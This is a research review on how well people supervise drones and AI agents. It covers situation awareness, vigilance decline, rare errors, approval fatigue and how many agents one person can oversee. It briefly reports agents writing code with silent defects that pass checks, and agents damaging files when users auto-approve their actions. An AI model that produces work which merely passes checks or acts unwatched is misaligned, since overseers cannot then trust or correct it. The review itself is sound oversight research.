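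Dekker argues that "loss of situation awareness" means only that the investigator now knows more than the operator did then. After an accident, it is always easy to pick out the few facts the operator missed. Dekker also worries about how courts use the phrase. In one criminal case, prosecutors argued that an operator was criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people because the operator had "lost situation awareness". In another case, a coroner found that a US fighter crew that dropped a bomb and killed three British soldiers in Afghanistan had lost awareness and were looking at the wrong village.

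According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen's summary, Endsley replied in the same debate that situation awareness is a distinct concept with a theory behind it, that it helps designers find out what to improve, and that using it does not imply blaming the operator.

This reply is convincing when researchers measure awareness before anything goes wrong. Suppose they freeze a simulated flight after ten minutes and find that some pilots don't know the wind direction, and those pilots later run out of battery more often. The explanation isn't circular, because the two measurements might not have been correlated. Accident investigators rarely have such a measurement. Saying that the drone crew in Uruzgan lost situation awareness adds almost nothing to saying that they were wrong about the vehicles. Saying which fact they missed or misread, and why, is more useful.

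Other critics find the three levels too neatly ordered. Moens and colleagues describe an alternative in which expectations guide what people look for, and what they find then changes their expectations. This alternative fits the Uruzgan case better than a sequence that starts with neutral perception, because the crew were looking for weapons from early on.

### Losing awareness when automation does the work

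*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarizes research showing that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but also lowers awareness and makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. A likely reason is that people keep track of what they need for their next action. A pilot flying by hand has to notice the wind because every correction depends on it, while a pilot supervising an autopilot can go for an hour without needing to know about it.

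Automating routine work also takes away the experience a person needs to step in when the automation fails, a point Dissanayake and colleagues cite from a 1983 paper by Bainbridge. One of the AI users they interviewed complained of coding skills "getting rusty".

In *Towards Combining UAV and Sensor Operator Roles in UAV-Enabled Visual Search*, Cooper and Goodrich (2008) looked at what people fail to notice when they search wilderness with a drone. They ran two informal studies and one larger experiment, all in simulation.

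In one informal study, five people watched video from drones on preprogrammed routes. The video, a map of the flight and a map for marking targets each had its own window. Every flight passed 10 targets, yet people marked an average of 16. They spotted the targets easily but couldn't tell that they had already marked some of them. They switched among the windows, spending one to five seconds on each.

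In the other informal study, eight people watched a preprogrammed flight on an integrated display, which projected the video onto a map of the terrain. They again found the targets easily, but when they had to draw the drone's route, which had only five straight stretches and four turns, their drawings looked almost random. Taking notes on paper helped them remember the turns but not where the drone had been, even when the researchers showed them where it started and stopped. In a real search, a person who can't say which ground the drone has covered won't know where to send it next, even if they have found every visible clue.

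In the main experiment, 21 people steered the drone by dragging a marker across the map, and an autopilot flew it there. They searched for 10 spheres scattered among 300 pyramids, using four views. People found fewer targets and raised more false alarms when they used a wide map with the video on a separate monitor than when they used the other three views, which showed usable video on the map itself. But they didn't make significantly more duplicate marks, so the experiment only partly supports the idea that an integrated display helps people remember what they have marked.

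Cooper and Goodrich had also expected people who chose the route to be more aware of it. That is plausible, but the experiment measured marks on the map rather than memory of the route, so it doesn't show whether they were right.

Showing supervisors more of what the automation is doing helps, but not consistently. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reports that such transparency tends to improve awareness, but that some versions demand more mental effort and the effects vary by task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* partly attributes the problem to designers who build agent displays around the agent's own processing. A scrolling list of tool calls accurately records what the agent did, but the supervisor still has to work out which calls matter.

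### Keeping track of several drones

In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) tried to measure awareness from eye movements. Five military helicopter pilots sat in a simulator and assigned tasks to drones, starting with one drone and ending with seven. Now and then they received a message to look at a particular drone, and the researchers timed how long their gaze took to find it. This should take longer when a pilot doesn't know where the drone is and has to search for it.

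The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. None of the differences was statistically significant. Shillig and colleagues had expected pilots to be able to keep track of five to seven drones, and they conclude that the limit is lower. The data are too weak to support that, because there were only five pilots and the times did not rise steadily with the number of drones. The errors are more informative. When pilots were unsure, they often looked at the wrong drone before the right one, and the wrong drone tended to be one they had used recently.

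The method also covers only location, which is a small part of perception. A pilot may look straight at a drone without knowing it has stopped responding.

Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating uncrewed vehicles on a space station inspection task. Situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But 30% of the participants showed no link between awareness and either measure of workload, so the average poorly predicts when any one person will lose awareness.

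### Handing a drone to another crew

Some drones can fly longer than anyone can safely work, so crews change over mid-flight. Crews may also transfer control to another station, for example when a team near the runway handles takeoff and a distant team then takes over. In *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, Tvaryanas (2006) reports that several military drones had mishaps during such handovers or as a result of them. In some cases the receiving station had the wrong settings, and in others the new operator didn't know enough about the state of the drone's systems.

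Tvaryanas knew of no experiments on drone handovers, so he relied partly on evidence from air traffic control, where people also take over a situation already in progress. In a 1959 experiment by Kidd and Kinkade, controllers performed markedly worse in the first five minutes after taking over. Their performance dropped about half as much when they had first shared control or had watched and listened to the work.

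A later study of real operations found that air traffic controllers' errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes after they took over a position, and that nearly half occurred within 30. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long controllers usually stayed at their positions. If most worked for about an hour at a time, half the errors would fall in the first 30 minutes even if handovers did no harm.

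Fewer handovers would mean longer shifts, and tired operators make mistakes too. In one Army study, drone operators preferred longer rotations because they felt these gave them better awareness, but this self-rating has the weaknesses described above. A handover can also reveal a fault. The outdated lost-link procedure that Hobbs describes went unnoticed until one crew passed the drone to the next.

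Someone who takes over a colleague's half-finished agent task is in a similar position to the new crew. The colleague may have approved an assumption or changed a permission hours earlier. The air traffic experiment suggests that the newcomer should follow the work for a while before taking charge, although it gives little indication of how long this should take with an agent.

### Confidence and silent defects in "Looks Fine to Me"

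*Looks Fine to Me* provides direct evidence that people who supervise agents feel better informed than they are. Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they chose not to check unimportant work, but others had noticed only afterwards that their checking had lapsed. One recalled that when an AI cited a nonexistent article, it "snapped me out of it".

The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function and the participant decided when it was ready to hand in. One task in each round came with correct code and one with a silent defect. In the third, the code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Everyone had to get a passing result before moving on, so nobody could ignore a visible failure. The instructions warned that the checks covered only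 basic functions and that passing them didn't prove the code correct.

Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Their confidence was high in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they resolved the defect and 4.12 when they didn't, a difference too small to help a manager much in deciding which work to recheck.

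The researchers showed participants their results after the first round. In the second round, they resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. But participants who missed a defect were still confident, with an average rating of 3.94.

The defects varied greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 people resolved a defect in a billing function, but only one of 12 resolved a defect in a scheduling function, which merged two classes if one began just as the other ended. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

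More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers), although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. This is a particular problem with coding agents, which let people produce code that they could not have written and may be unable to check.

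Participants who resolved a defect took nearly twice as long as those who missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing (62% versus 43%), which would fit with reading the code and thinking about it.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success from the agent may have been enough to restore their trust.

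But these groups are very small. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and two more catches would have tripled the lower figure. The groups also had different mixes of tasks, although the difference in catch rates remained significant after the researchers adjusted for this. Over the whole experiment, participants caught about two in five silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the short-lived effect suggestive, which seems right.

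The experiment also differed from ordinary work in ways that could raise or lower the detection rate. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be with a good agent. But some participants said they checked less because nothing important depended on the result. The published results also include hits but not false alarms, so it's unclear from them how often people suspected correct code.

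### Feeling informed, looking active and catching the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded how carefully people thought they had checked, what they actually did, and whether they fixed the defect. The table shows what happened to the 71 silent defects at each stage of checking.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
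| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps, which brings the total to 28.

Nearly everyone looked active, but in 23 tasks the extra checks were generic. People reran an example that came with the task or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. A log of their activity would have shown them testing code, and they may well have felt that they were.

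The billing task shows why such checks can fail. The function was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge might not reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

In five tasks, people produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant, which in Endsley's terms is a failure of comprehension. A display that put the expected result beside the actual one might have helped them, while showing the same output more prominently might not have.

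People recognized the defect in 19 tasks in the second round, up from 11 in the first. The improvement didn't come from checking more often, since they went beyond the required checks in 33 of 36 tasks in the first round and 32 of 35 in the second. But more of their checks in the second round concerned the specific requirements of the task. One participant said that the first set of results had suggested "a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of seeing the first results.

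Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked did carry some information, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, since some people give higher ratings than others. A supervisor who feels less thorough than usual has a reason to look again, but an employer can't use the ratings to identify its most careful reviewers.

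Sensors that recorded participants' eye movements, heart activity and breathing did no better. Some eye measures differed between hits and misses across the whole group, but the differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared tasks done by the same person. Heart activity and breathing didn't distinguish hits from misses. A system that used these signals to estimate whether its user was really checking the work would often have been wrong.

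The participants who caught defects usually did so by asking how the particular piece of code might be wrong and then testing for that error. One noticed that the example supplied with a task never tested whether the function treated capital and small letters alike, tried it, and found that the code failed. Another ran the test cases and the required checks, saw both pass, and "assumed the solution was correct".

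## The vigilance decrement in drone monitoring and agent review

The people in that experiment typically finished each task within minutes. Military drone pilots watch for much longer. Hart's 2010 MIT master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, puts the average shift at 12 hours in the US Air Force and 8 hours in the US Army. Well before the end of such a shift, people often start to miss signals they would have caught at the beginning. MITRE's research review, *The Watching*, traces this finding to radar operators in the Second World War, whose chance of detecting a signal fell sharply as their watch went on.

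### A fall in detection over time

The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection over time, so a low average detection rate doesn't establish one. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and colleagues had planted. They may have done just as badly on the first message as on the last. A rest break might help reviewers who get worse as they go on, but reviewers who miss as many errors at the start probably need something else, such as more time or a better display.

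Boredom and fatigue are also different from a decrement. Boredom is a feeling, and a bored pilot may still catch every signal. Hart describes a study of Predator drone crews in which 92% of pilots reported "moderate" to "total" boredom, but this figure doesn't measure how many signals they missed. Fatigue usually comes from a lack of sleep and can make a pilot miss signals from the first minute. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter about armored vehicle crews, notes that people are poorly suited to watching for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep. Both can contribute to a decrement, but researchers can establish that a decrement occurred only by measuring detection at several points in time.

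Even a clear fall in hits can reflect either lower sensitivity (d′) or less readiness to report. Suppose Ana, the supervisor who caught 60% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 10%, catches only 45% after an hour. If her false-alarm rate is still 10%, her sensitivity has dropped from 1.5 to 1.2. If her false-alarm rate has dropped to 5%, her sensitivity is still 1.5 and she is less ready to report, perhaps because she has learned that faults are rare.

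### Why people miss more signals as time goes on

The best-known explanation, which the psychologist Joel Warm and colleagues argued for, is that watching for rare signals is hard mental work that uses up attention faster than it can recover, so people miss signals. If this is right, harder tasks should produce steeper declines, and See and colleagues found this pattern in 1995 when they combined the results of earlier experiments. Hart also describes a study in which blood flow in the brain slowed steadily as people performed vigilance tasks. This fits the explanation, although blood flow might also slow if people were trying less.

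Other researchers blame the decrement on too little work, arguing that a person with almost nothing to do drifts away from the task or carries on with it mindlessly. Grier and colleagues (2003) tested the idea of mindlessness with two versions of a watching task. In the standard version, people pressed a button when they saw a rare signal. In the other, which was meant to encourage mindless responses, they pressed it for every event except the signal. Detection fell over time in both versions. People also rated both as demanding, which is hard to explain if they had stopped paying attention.

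Tired people may also ration their effort. A pilot who has watched for an hour may decide, without quite noticing, that a quick look is good enough. This would differ from a real shortage of attention because detection should recover as soon as the pilot has a reason to try harder.

Hancock argued in 2013 that the experiments themselves produce much of the vigilance decrement. A typical laboratory task combines a dull display with no control over what happens, so people get bored and feel that nothing depends on them. Real monitoring jobs often include breaks and other things to do. Warm and colleagues had taken almost the opposite view, expecting automation to turn more and more real jobs into passive watching, however good the display.

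Researchers still disagree about whether vigilance declines because a supply of attention runs out. Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that this doesn't adequately explain the decline. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied that this criticism ignores crucial findings from more than 70 years of research and uses "task engagement" in a different sense from most researchers. The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody can measure the supply directly. If the only sign that attention has run out is that people miss more signals, the explanation is circular in the same way as some that appeal to lost situation awareness.

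### Four simulated drones for two hours

Operating several drones is a useful test because, unlike in the classic laboratory task, the operator switches between jobs, which might let attention recover, and has help from automation. In 2019, researchers mainly from the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory published an experiment in which 131 psychology students supervised four simulated drones for two hours.

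Software flew the routes. The students dealt with about two events a minute, including chat messages, warning lights and unidentified aircraft. Two of their jobs involved images from the drones. In the harder one, a photograph showed several tanks, some of which the software had marked as enemies. The student had 20 seconds to accept or change the software's recommendation on whether to authorize a strike. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. In the easier job, the student counted green diamonds among other green shapes, and the software again suggested an answer.

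The software's recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and 60% of the time for the rest. People usually do better without help that unreliable. With the unreliable software, accuracy on the tank task was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. It was lowest between minutes 90 and 105, when the effect size relative to the first 15 minutes was about 2 (researchers usually call 0.8 large). With the reliable software, the main dip was smaller and lasted from about minute 60 to minute 90. Accuracy on the diamond task was unsteady in the first hour but held up fairly well in the second.

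These results give some support to the idea that attention is in limited supply, since the worst decline came on the harder task with the less helpful software. But the students rated their overall workload at only 36 out of 100. They became much less engaged over the two hours without becoming more distressed, which sounds more like boredom than exhaustion. The recovery is also hard to explain if they had run out of attention. They probably made an extra effort because the map showed that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. The researchers think that a slow drain on attention and a loss of motivation both contributed to the decline.

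The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Each student saw only seven to nine tank images per 15-minute interval, so a few unusually hard images could have lowered an interval's average. This may have happened on the diamond task, where both groups did markedly worse in the second and fourth intervals but recovered in the third.

The researchers also measured dependence on automation as the share of images where students confirmed the software's recommendation. They had expected it to rise, because agreeing with the software takes less effort than checking it. On the tank task it fell, especially among students with the unreliable software. Compared with how often the software was right, students agreed with it too often at the start and not often enough by the end.

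The researchers suggest that judging the software's advice is a separate task, and that tired students stopped doing it and relied on their own first impressions. The students may also have learned from experience that the software made mistakes, although this explanation is weaker for the group whose software was usually right. Either way, a tired supervisor doesn't necessarily approve everything.

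### An earlier decline among soldiers

Kelley and colleagues found a much earlier decline. In a drone simulator at an Army laboratory, 22 soldiers watched symbols on a map, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. On the first day, each soldier spent two hours on a quiet version with 4 events a minute and two hours on a busy version with 19, with a 15-minute break between them. The quiet version resembled the long, uneventful watches that drone operators describe, although real missions are often quieter still.

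In the quiet version, average accuracy was about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. In the busy version, accuracy averaged about 91% and did not change significantly. Across both versions, response times rose from 1.04 seconds to 1.21 and then 1.28, and leveled off by 45 minutes.

The evidence that the quiet caused the decline is weak. Kelley and colleagues found no significant effects when they analyzed accuracy in both versions together, and found the decline in the quiet version only when they analyzed it separately. On the second day, accuracy fell in the busy version too. The experiment supports the claim that detection can decline early more strongly than the claim that quiet watches are worse than busy ones.

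### Why the decline began at different times

The students in Florida maintained their performance on the tank task for about 45 minutes, while the soldiers were already less accurate in their second 15 minutes. Both experiments averaged results over 15-minute intervals, so we can't tell exactly when either decline began, but averaging alone can't explain such a large difference in timing.

The soldiers had to keep watching one map for the next change, while the students' images waited in a queue for 20 or 30 seconds. Between images, the students answered messages or dealt with warning lights. If attention recovers when people switch tasks, the students' work was easier. MITRE's review lists brief, faint and improbable signals among those that produce the greatest decrement. The students' images were not brief, because each stayed on the screen until someone opened it.

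Preparation may also have mattered. The students trained for about an hour and the soldiers for ten minutes. The soldiers had gone without caffeine for at least 16 hours, which made the experiment better controlled, but a real crew on a long shift would probably be drinking coffee.

Davies and Parasuraman reported in 1982 that the vigilance decrement is greater when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. This could also affect people who supervise agents. A reviewer who read the instructions an hour ago and checks each step from memory has a harder task than one who has the instructions beside the trace.

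No single onset time applies to every kind of monitoring. Kelley and colleagues cite research in which the decrement appeared within 30 minutes, and within as little as five when the task was very demanding. Those figures are a reason to test a new display for longer than five minutes, but an employer can't use them to work out when its own staff need a break.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

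Hart's experiment at MIT lasted four hours and gave people very little to do. Thirty participants, working in groups of three in the same room, each supervised a simulated team of three drones, one of them armed, and a boat. Software planned the vehicles' movements. Participants identified targets, approved attacks and reviewed the software's plans every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They had snacks, phones and a second computer screen, and the best performer would win a $250 gift card.

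Hart filmed the participants and classified what they were doing throughout the session. On average they concentrated on the display 34% of the time, watched it while doing something else 22% of the time and ignored it for the remaining 44%. Most of the distraction involved reading, homework, email or a phone. One person slept for almost half an hour, and one group debated politics for about two hours. The time they spent concentrating on the display fell after the first hour and leveled off in the last two hours.

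This is evidence that attention declined, but it doesn't show whether detection did, because each participant had only four targets to find in four hours, too few to calculate an hourly hit rate. People who concentrated more tended to find and destroy targets more successfully, but the relationship fell just short of statistical significance. The best performer concentrated 75% of the time, but three of the top eight concentrated only 31%, 21% and 17% of the time.

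The participants also made work for themselves, and many created extra searches or asked for new plans. The required tasks would have taken less than 2% of their time, but they were busy for 11.4% of it on average. The interval between the software's prompts did not significantly affect how busy they were. Those who did more found targets faster, but their vehicles tracked the targets less well because the extra commands interrupted the software. People with too little to do may interfere with an automated system that was working well.

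### Attempts to prevent lapses

On the second day of the experiment, Kelley and colleagues tested two remedies. Five soldiers steered a camera by hand as a secondary task, five wore a visor that shone bright blue-green light at them for five minutes before the session and again during the break, and ten had no remedy. The groups' accuracy seemed to follow different patterns in the quiet version, but no individual comparison was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The result is inconclusive because the pandemic had cut the sample, and groups of five are too small to show that a remedy doesn't work.

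Evidence on secondary tasks in other settings is mixed. St. John and Risser reported in 2007 that interrupting a monitoring session with brief tasks reduced the decline in vigilance, but a later experiment with 45-minute sessions did not reproduce the benefit.

Alerts have not worked much better. One of the best performers in Hart's experiment was distracted about 45% of the time but regularly returned to the display. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to encourage the same habit with chimes that sounded at a varying rate over the session. Nine MIT students each completed two four-hour sessions, one with the chimes and one without. The chimes did not significantly change their scores or how they divided their attention, and some students found it confusing to be reminded to look at a screen they were already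 watching.

These students were unusually attentive, distracted only 12% of the time, so the chimes had little to improve. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that alerts could still help people who are easily distracted. Their evidence is one student, the least attentive, who scored above the group average with the chimes and below it without them. But that student's own score was lower with the chimes, and the session with chimes was also the student's first, so the evidence is ambiguous.

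*Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators* (2014), a Canadian defense report, describes a similar attempt with vibrations. It found a vigilance decrement in every condition and no significant evidence that the vibrations helped. People performed better in every condition when the signals they had to detect were sounds instead of images.

Changing the task has produced more encouraging results. In *Target Acquisition with UAVS* (Gunn, Nelson and colleagues, 2002), people watched for warnings of a threat and then took manual control to find the target. The experiment compared a sensory display, in which a warning looks different from an ordinary event, with a cognitive display, in which people have to interpret symbols or numbers to recognize a warning. With the sensory display, their sensitivity was higher, since they detected more threats and raised fewer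 false alarms. They also found targets faster and reported a lighter workload.

The display therefore raised the level of detection, but it didn't necessarily slow the decline. Sensory tasks are typically more prone to a decrement than cognitive ones. In 2005, Gunn and colleagues reported a decrement during a watch for threat warnings of about 32 minutes. A display can be worth using because people catch more with it throughout a watch, even if their performance still declines.

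In a 2007 follow-up by Parsons, Warm and colleagues, people who detected a threat could destroy it with the mouse, and the decrement disappeared. This supports Hancock's argument that people lose interest when nothing depends on them. But it also fits the idea that attention is in limited supply, since a short action breaks up the watching and may let attention recover. Acting on a detection doesn't always prevent the decrement, which still appeared in Gunn's experiments even though people there also had something to do after they detected a threat. A system that lets supervisors correct an agent's error on the spot might keep them more alert than one that only lets them flag it. These drone experiments give a reason to test that idea but don't prove it.

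### What is known about long reviews of agents' work

A limited search found no experiment that measured how well people detect an agent's errors over the course of a long review session, and none that varied how rare those errors were. The two rounds that Dissanayake and colleagues ran can't show how detection changes over a session, because participants saw their results between rounds.

Research on computer security comes closer. In *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), 24 volunteers watched lists of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. New entries appeared at the top and pushed older ones down. Volunteers had to press a key within three seconds if a new entry exactly matched one already in its column. The display updated either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of updates contained a match. Six volunteers were assigned to each of the four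 combinations.

| Pace and share of updates with a match | Minutes 1–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a minute, 20% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 8 a minute, 5% | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 16 a minute, 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 16 a minute, 5% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |

The table gives the share of matches that people caught. Across all four groups, this fell from about 80% in the first half hour to 69% in the last ten minutes. Pace made a bigger difference, as people caught 89% of matches at the slower pace and 66% at the faster one. They also caught a smaller share when matches were rare (72%) than when they were common (83%).

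The results for individual groups are less reliable. In the group with slower updates and rare matches, each person had only four matches to find in ten minutes, so the drop from 96% to 75% was five more misses among six people. The group with fast updates and common matches showed no decline, but the differences in decline between groups were not statistically significant.

Sawyer and colleagues point out that real attacks are probably much rarer than one update in twenty, so people may perform worse in security work than these figures suggest. They may perform better when reviewing an agent's trace, because most reviewers set their own pace and can return to a suspicious step, which doesn't disappear after three seconds. Someone watching an agent live has less of this advantage because the agent keeps working.

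Many supervisors of agents also don't watch continuously for long periods. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before intervention. A day of short checks could still be tiring, but a 40-minute experiment without a break doesn't represent that work well.

### When errors are rare

When errors are rare, reviewers can miss many of them even if their performance doesn't decline over time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems and varied how common the target was. The rarer the target, the more often people missed it and the less often they raised false alarms. People who rarely see a target apparently come to expect that it won't be there and want stronger evidence before they report one.

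Adding a second reviewer may not reduce missed faults. At 10% target prevalence in one of the experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining more people's judgments did not reduce the misses. If each reviewer independently misses a fault 60% of the time, a majority vote of three reviewers misses it about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of nine about 73%. Reviewers who share a bias toward finding nothing wrong outvote the one who noticed the fault. For serious faults in agents' work, it may be better to investigate whenever any reviewer objects, although this would also produce more false alarms.

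As agents improve and their faults become rarer, a supervisor might miss a larger share of them, even if the remaining faults were no harder to spot. The total number of undetected faults would still fall if the fault rate dropped by a larger factor than the supervisor's miss rate rose. For example, if the fault rate fell from 10% to 2% while the miss rate rose from 40% to 70%, undetected faults would drop from 40 to 14 in every 1,000 tasks.

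Researchers have had to make assumptions about how reviewers behave over a session. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) studies how to ask people for permission before an agent does something risky, such as paying a new recipient. To model fatigue, it assumes that each prompt in a ten-task session makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of approval policies depends on how strong this effect is assumed to be, so measurements of real people could change the recommended design.

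*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how such a measurement might work, though its reviewer was an AI. In 540 separate sessions, a Claude model could check a draft financial brief against the original company statements. Some drafts were correct and others contained one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The researchers controlled the error rate and what they told the reviewer about it. The results are not direct evidence about people, and separate sessions can't show how attention changes over an afternoon. Showing people the same drafts one after another, with the errors placed at random, could address both limitations.

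### Checking less after repeated success

People also check an agent's work less closely once it has gone well for a while. This has a different cause from a vigilance decrement, though it can look like one, and it can develop over weeks. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described gradually becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping a review when they were short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and doesn't necessarily mean that trust has grown.

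Many users stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them. Some of these users knew the risk but preferred it to answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The vigilance decrement doesn't explain their problems, because they had stopped watching the agent.

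Checking less can be sensible, because a supervisor who examines every step saves little time by using an agent, and a good record is some evidence that the agent is reliable. But that evidence is weaker if the supervisor misses faults. Suppose an agent gets one task in 20 wrong. A supervisor who caught every fault would have about an 8% chance of finding none in 50 tasks. For a supervisor who caught 39% of faults, the rate at which Dissanayake's participants resolved silent defects, the chance would be about 37%. If the good record then leads to fewer checks, the supervisor will catch even fewer faults, and the agent will seem even more reliable.

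An average approval rate, such as the 97% that Anthropic reports for permission requests in Claude Code, can't show whether there is a vigilance decrement. The rate might climb during each session and reset the next morning, rise slowly over months, or be high from a user's first day. Timestamped records of individual approvals could distinguish these patterns.

An experiment could also compare the effects of taking a break and discovering a serious fault. If long watching is the problem, a break should improve detection even when the supervisor learns nothing new about the agent. If the supervisor trusts the agent too much, a break should do little, but discovering a serious fault should make the supervisor check more closely again, at least for a while.

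## Workload and how many aircraft or agents one person can supervise

Someone supervising a single drone or agent may often have too little to do. Assigning them more keeps them busier and saves money, but two may then need help at the same moment, and one has to wait. How many a person can manage depends on how much attention each one takes. Researchers have several ways of measuring that, none very good alone.

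### Measuring workload

The easiest way to measure workload is to ask people to rate it. In the NASA Task Load Index, as described in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each on a 21-step scale. These ratings can show that a display is exhausting to use, but they are a poor guide to whether people still catch faults. The Florida students, for example, rated their workload as low even though their accuracy declined.

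Another way to measure workload is to give people a second task and see how much of it they get done. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine someone who guides a robot through a wood while counting bullfinches in the trees. If a new control screen lets the person count more birds without slowing the robot, the robot must be taking less of their attention. In an experiment they describe, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control and completed many more sums when the robot handled more of the driving. However, the second task adds work, so it may cause some of the overload it is supposed to measure.

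Sensors avoid this problem because they don't interrupt anyone. For *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, a study of delivery drones, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) fitted pilots with a chest strap, an eye tracker, a microphone and armbands. An algorithm turned signals such as heart rate, blinking and speech into a workload score from 0 to 100, where scores below 20 counted as underload and scores of 60 or more as overload. But stress also affects heart rate, and light affects pupil size. Dissanayake and colleagues couldn't tell from sensors of this kind which participants had caught a defect.

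The last measure is the share of time an operator is busy. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. It is hard to tell when someone is busy because, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, most of the effort of dealing with a robot is mental. An observer can't tell whether a person looking at the screen is thinking about the robot or daydreaming.

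### Too much work and too little

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, expect people to perform best at a moderate workload. Under a heavy load, tasks compete for attention, and a supervisor absorbed in one drone may not notice a problem with another. Under a light load, people get bored or assume all is well, and their attention wanders, as it did in Hart's experiment.

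A supervisor's workload can rise very quickly. Mitchell and colleagues blame a 1999 Predator accident in Bosnia on the extra work that icing suddenly created for a crew flying only one aircraft. The crew's average workload over the whole flight might still have looked comfortable. An employer who wants to know whether a supervisor can cope with several agents should therefore look at the worst ten minutes as well as the average hour.

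### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is an estimate of how many drones, robots or agents one person can supervise at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to bring it back to that level.

Suppose an agent runs for 12 minutes alone and then needs 3 minutes of review. Each cycle lasts 15 minutes, and the supervisor's attention is on this agent for 3 of them, or one fifth of the time. Five such agents would therefore take up all of the supervisor's time. Olsen and Goodrich write this as

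fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time,

which is (3 + 12) / 3 = 5. Cummings and Mitchell divide it out to get neglect time / interaction time + 1, or 12 / 3 + 1. The added one is the agent under review while the other four are working.

This works only if the agents finish at neat three-minute intervals and the supervisor turns to each one immediately. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time:

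fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With one minute of waiting per intervention, the estimate is 12 / (3 + 1) + 1 = 4. (The 2005 report writes the formula differently, because its total for waiting includes some time that already belongs to the interaction and has to be subtracted again. The result is the same.)

A machine may wait because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help, or because the supervisor is busy with another one. The formula treats both waits alike, which is questionable. Counting the first makes sense because the supervisor is losing time. But when one agent waits while the supervisor reviews another, the formula already includes the review time, so adding the wait arguably counts the same minutes twice. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit given human limitations, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles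 a person could control.

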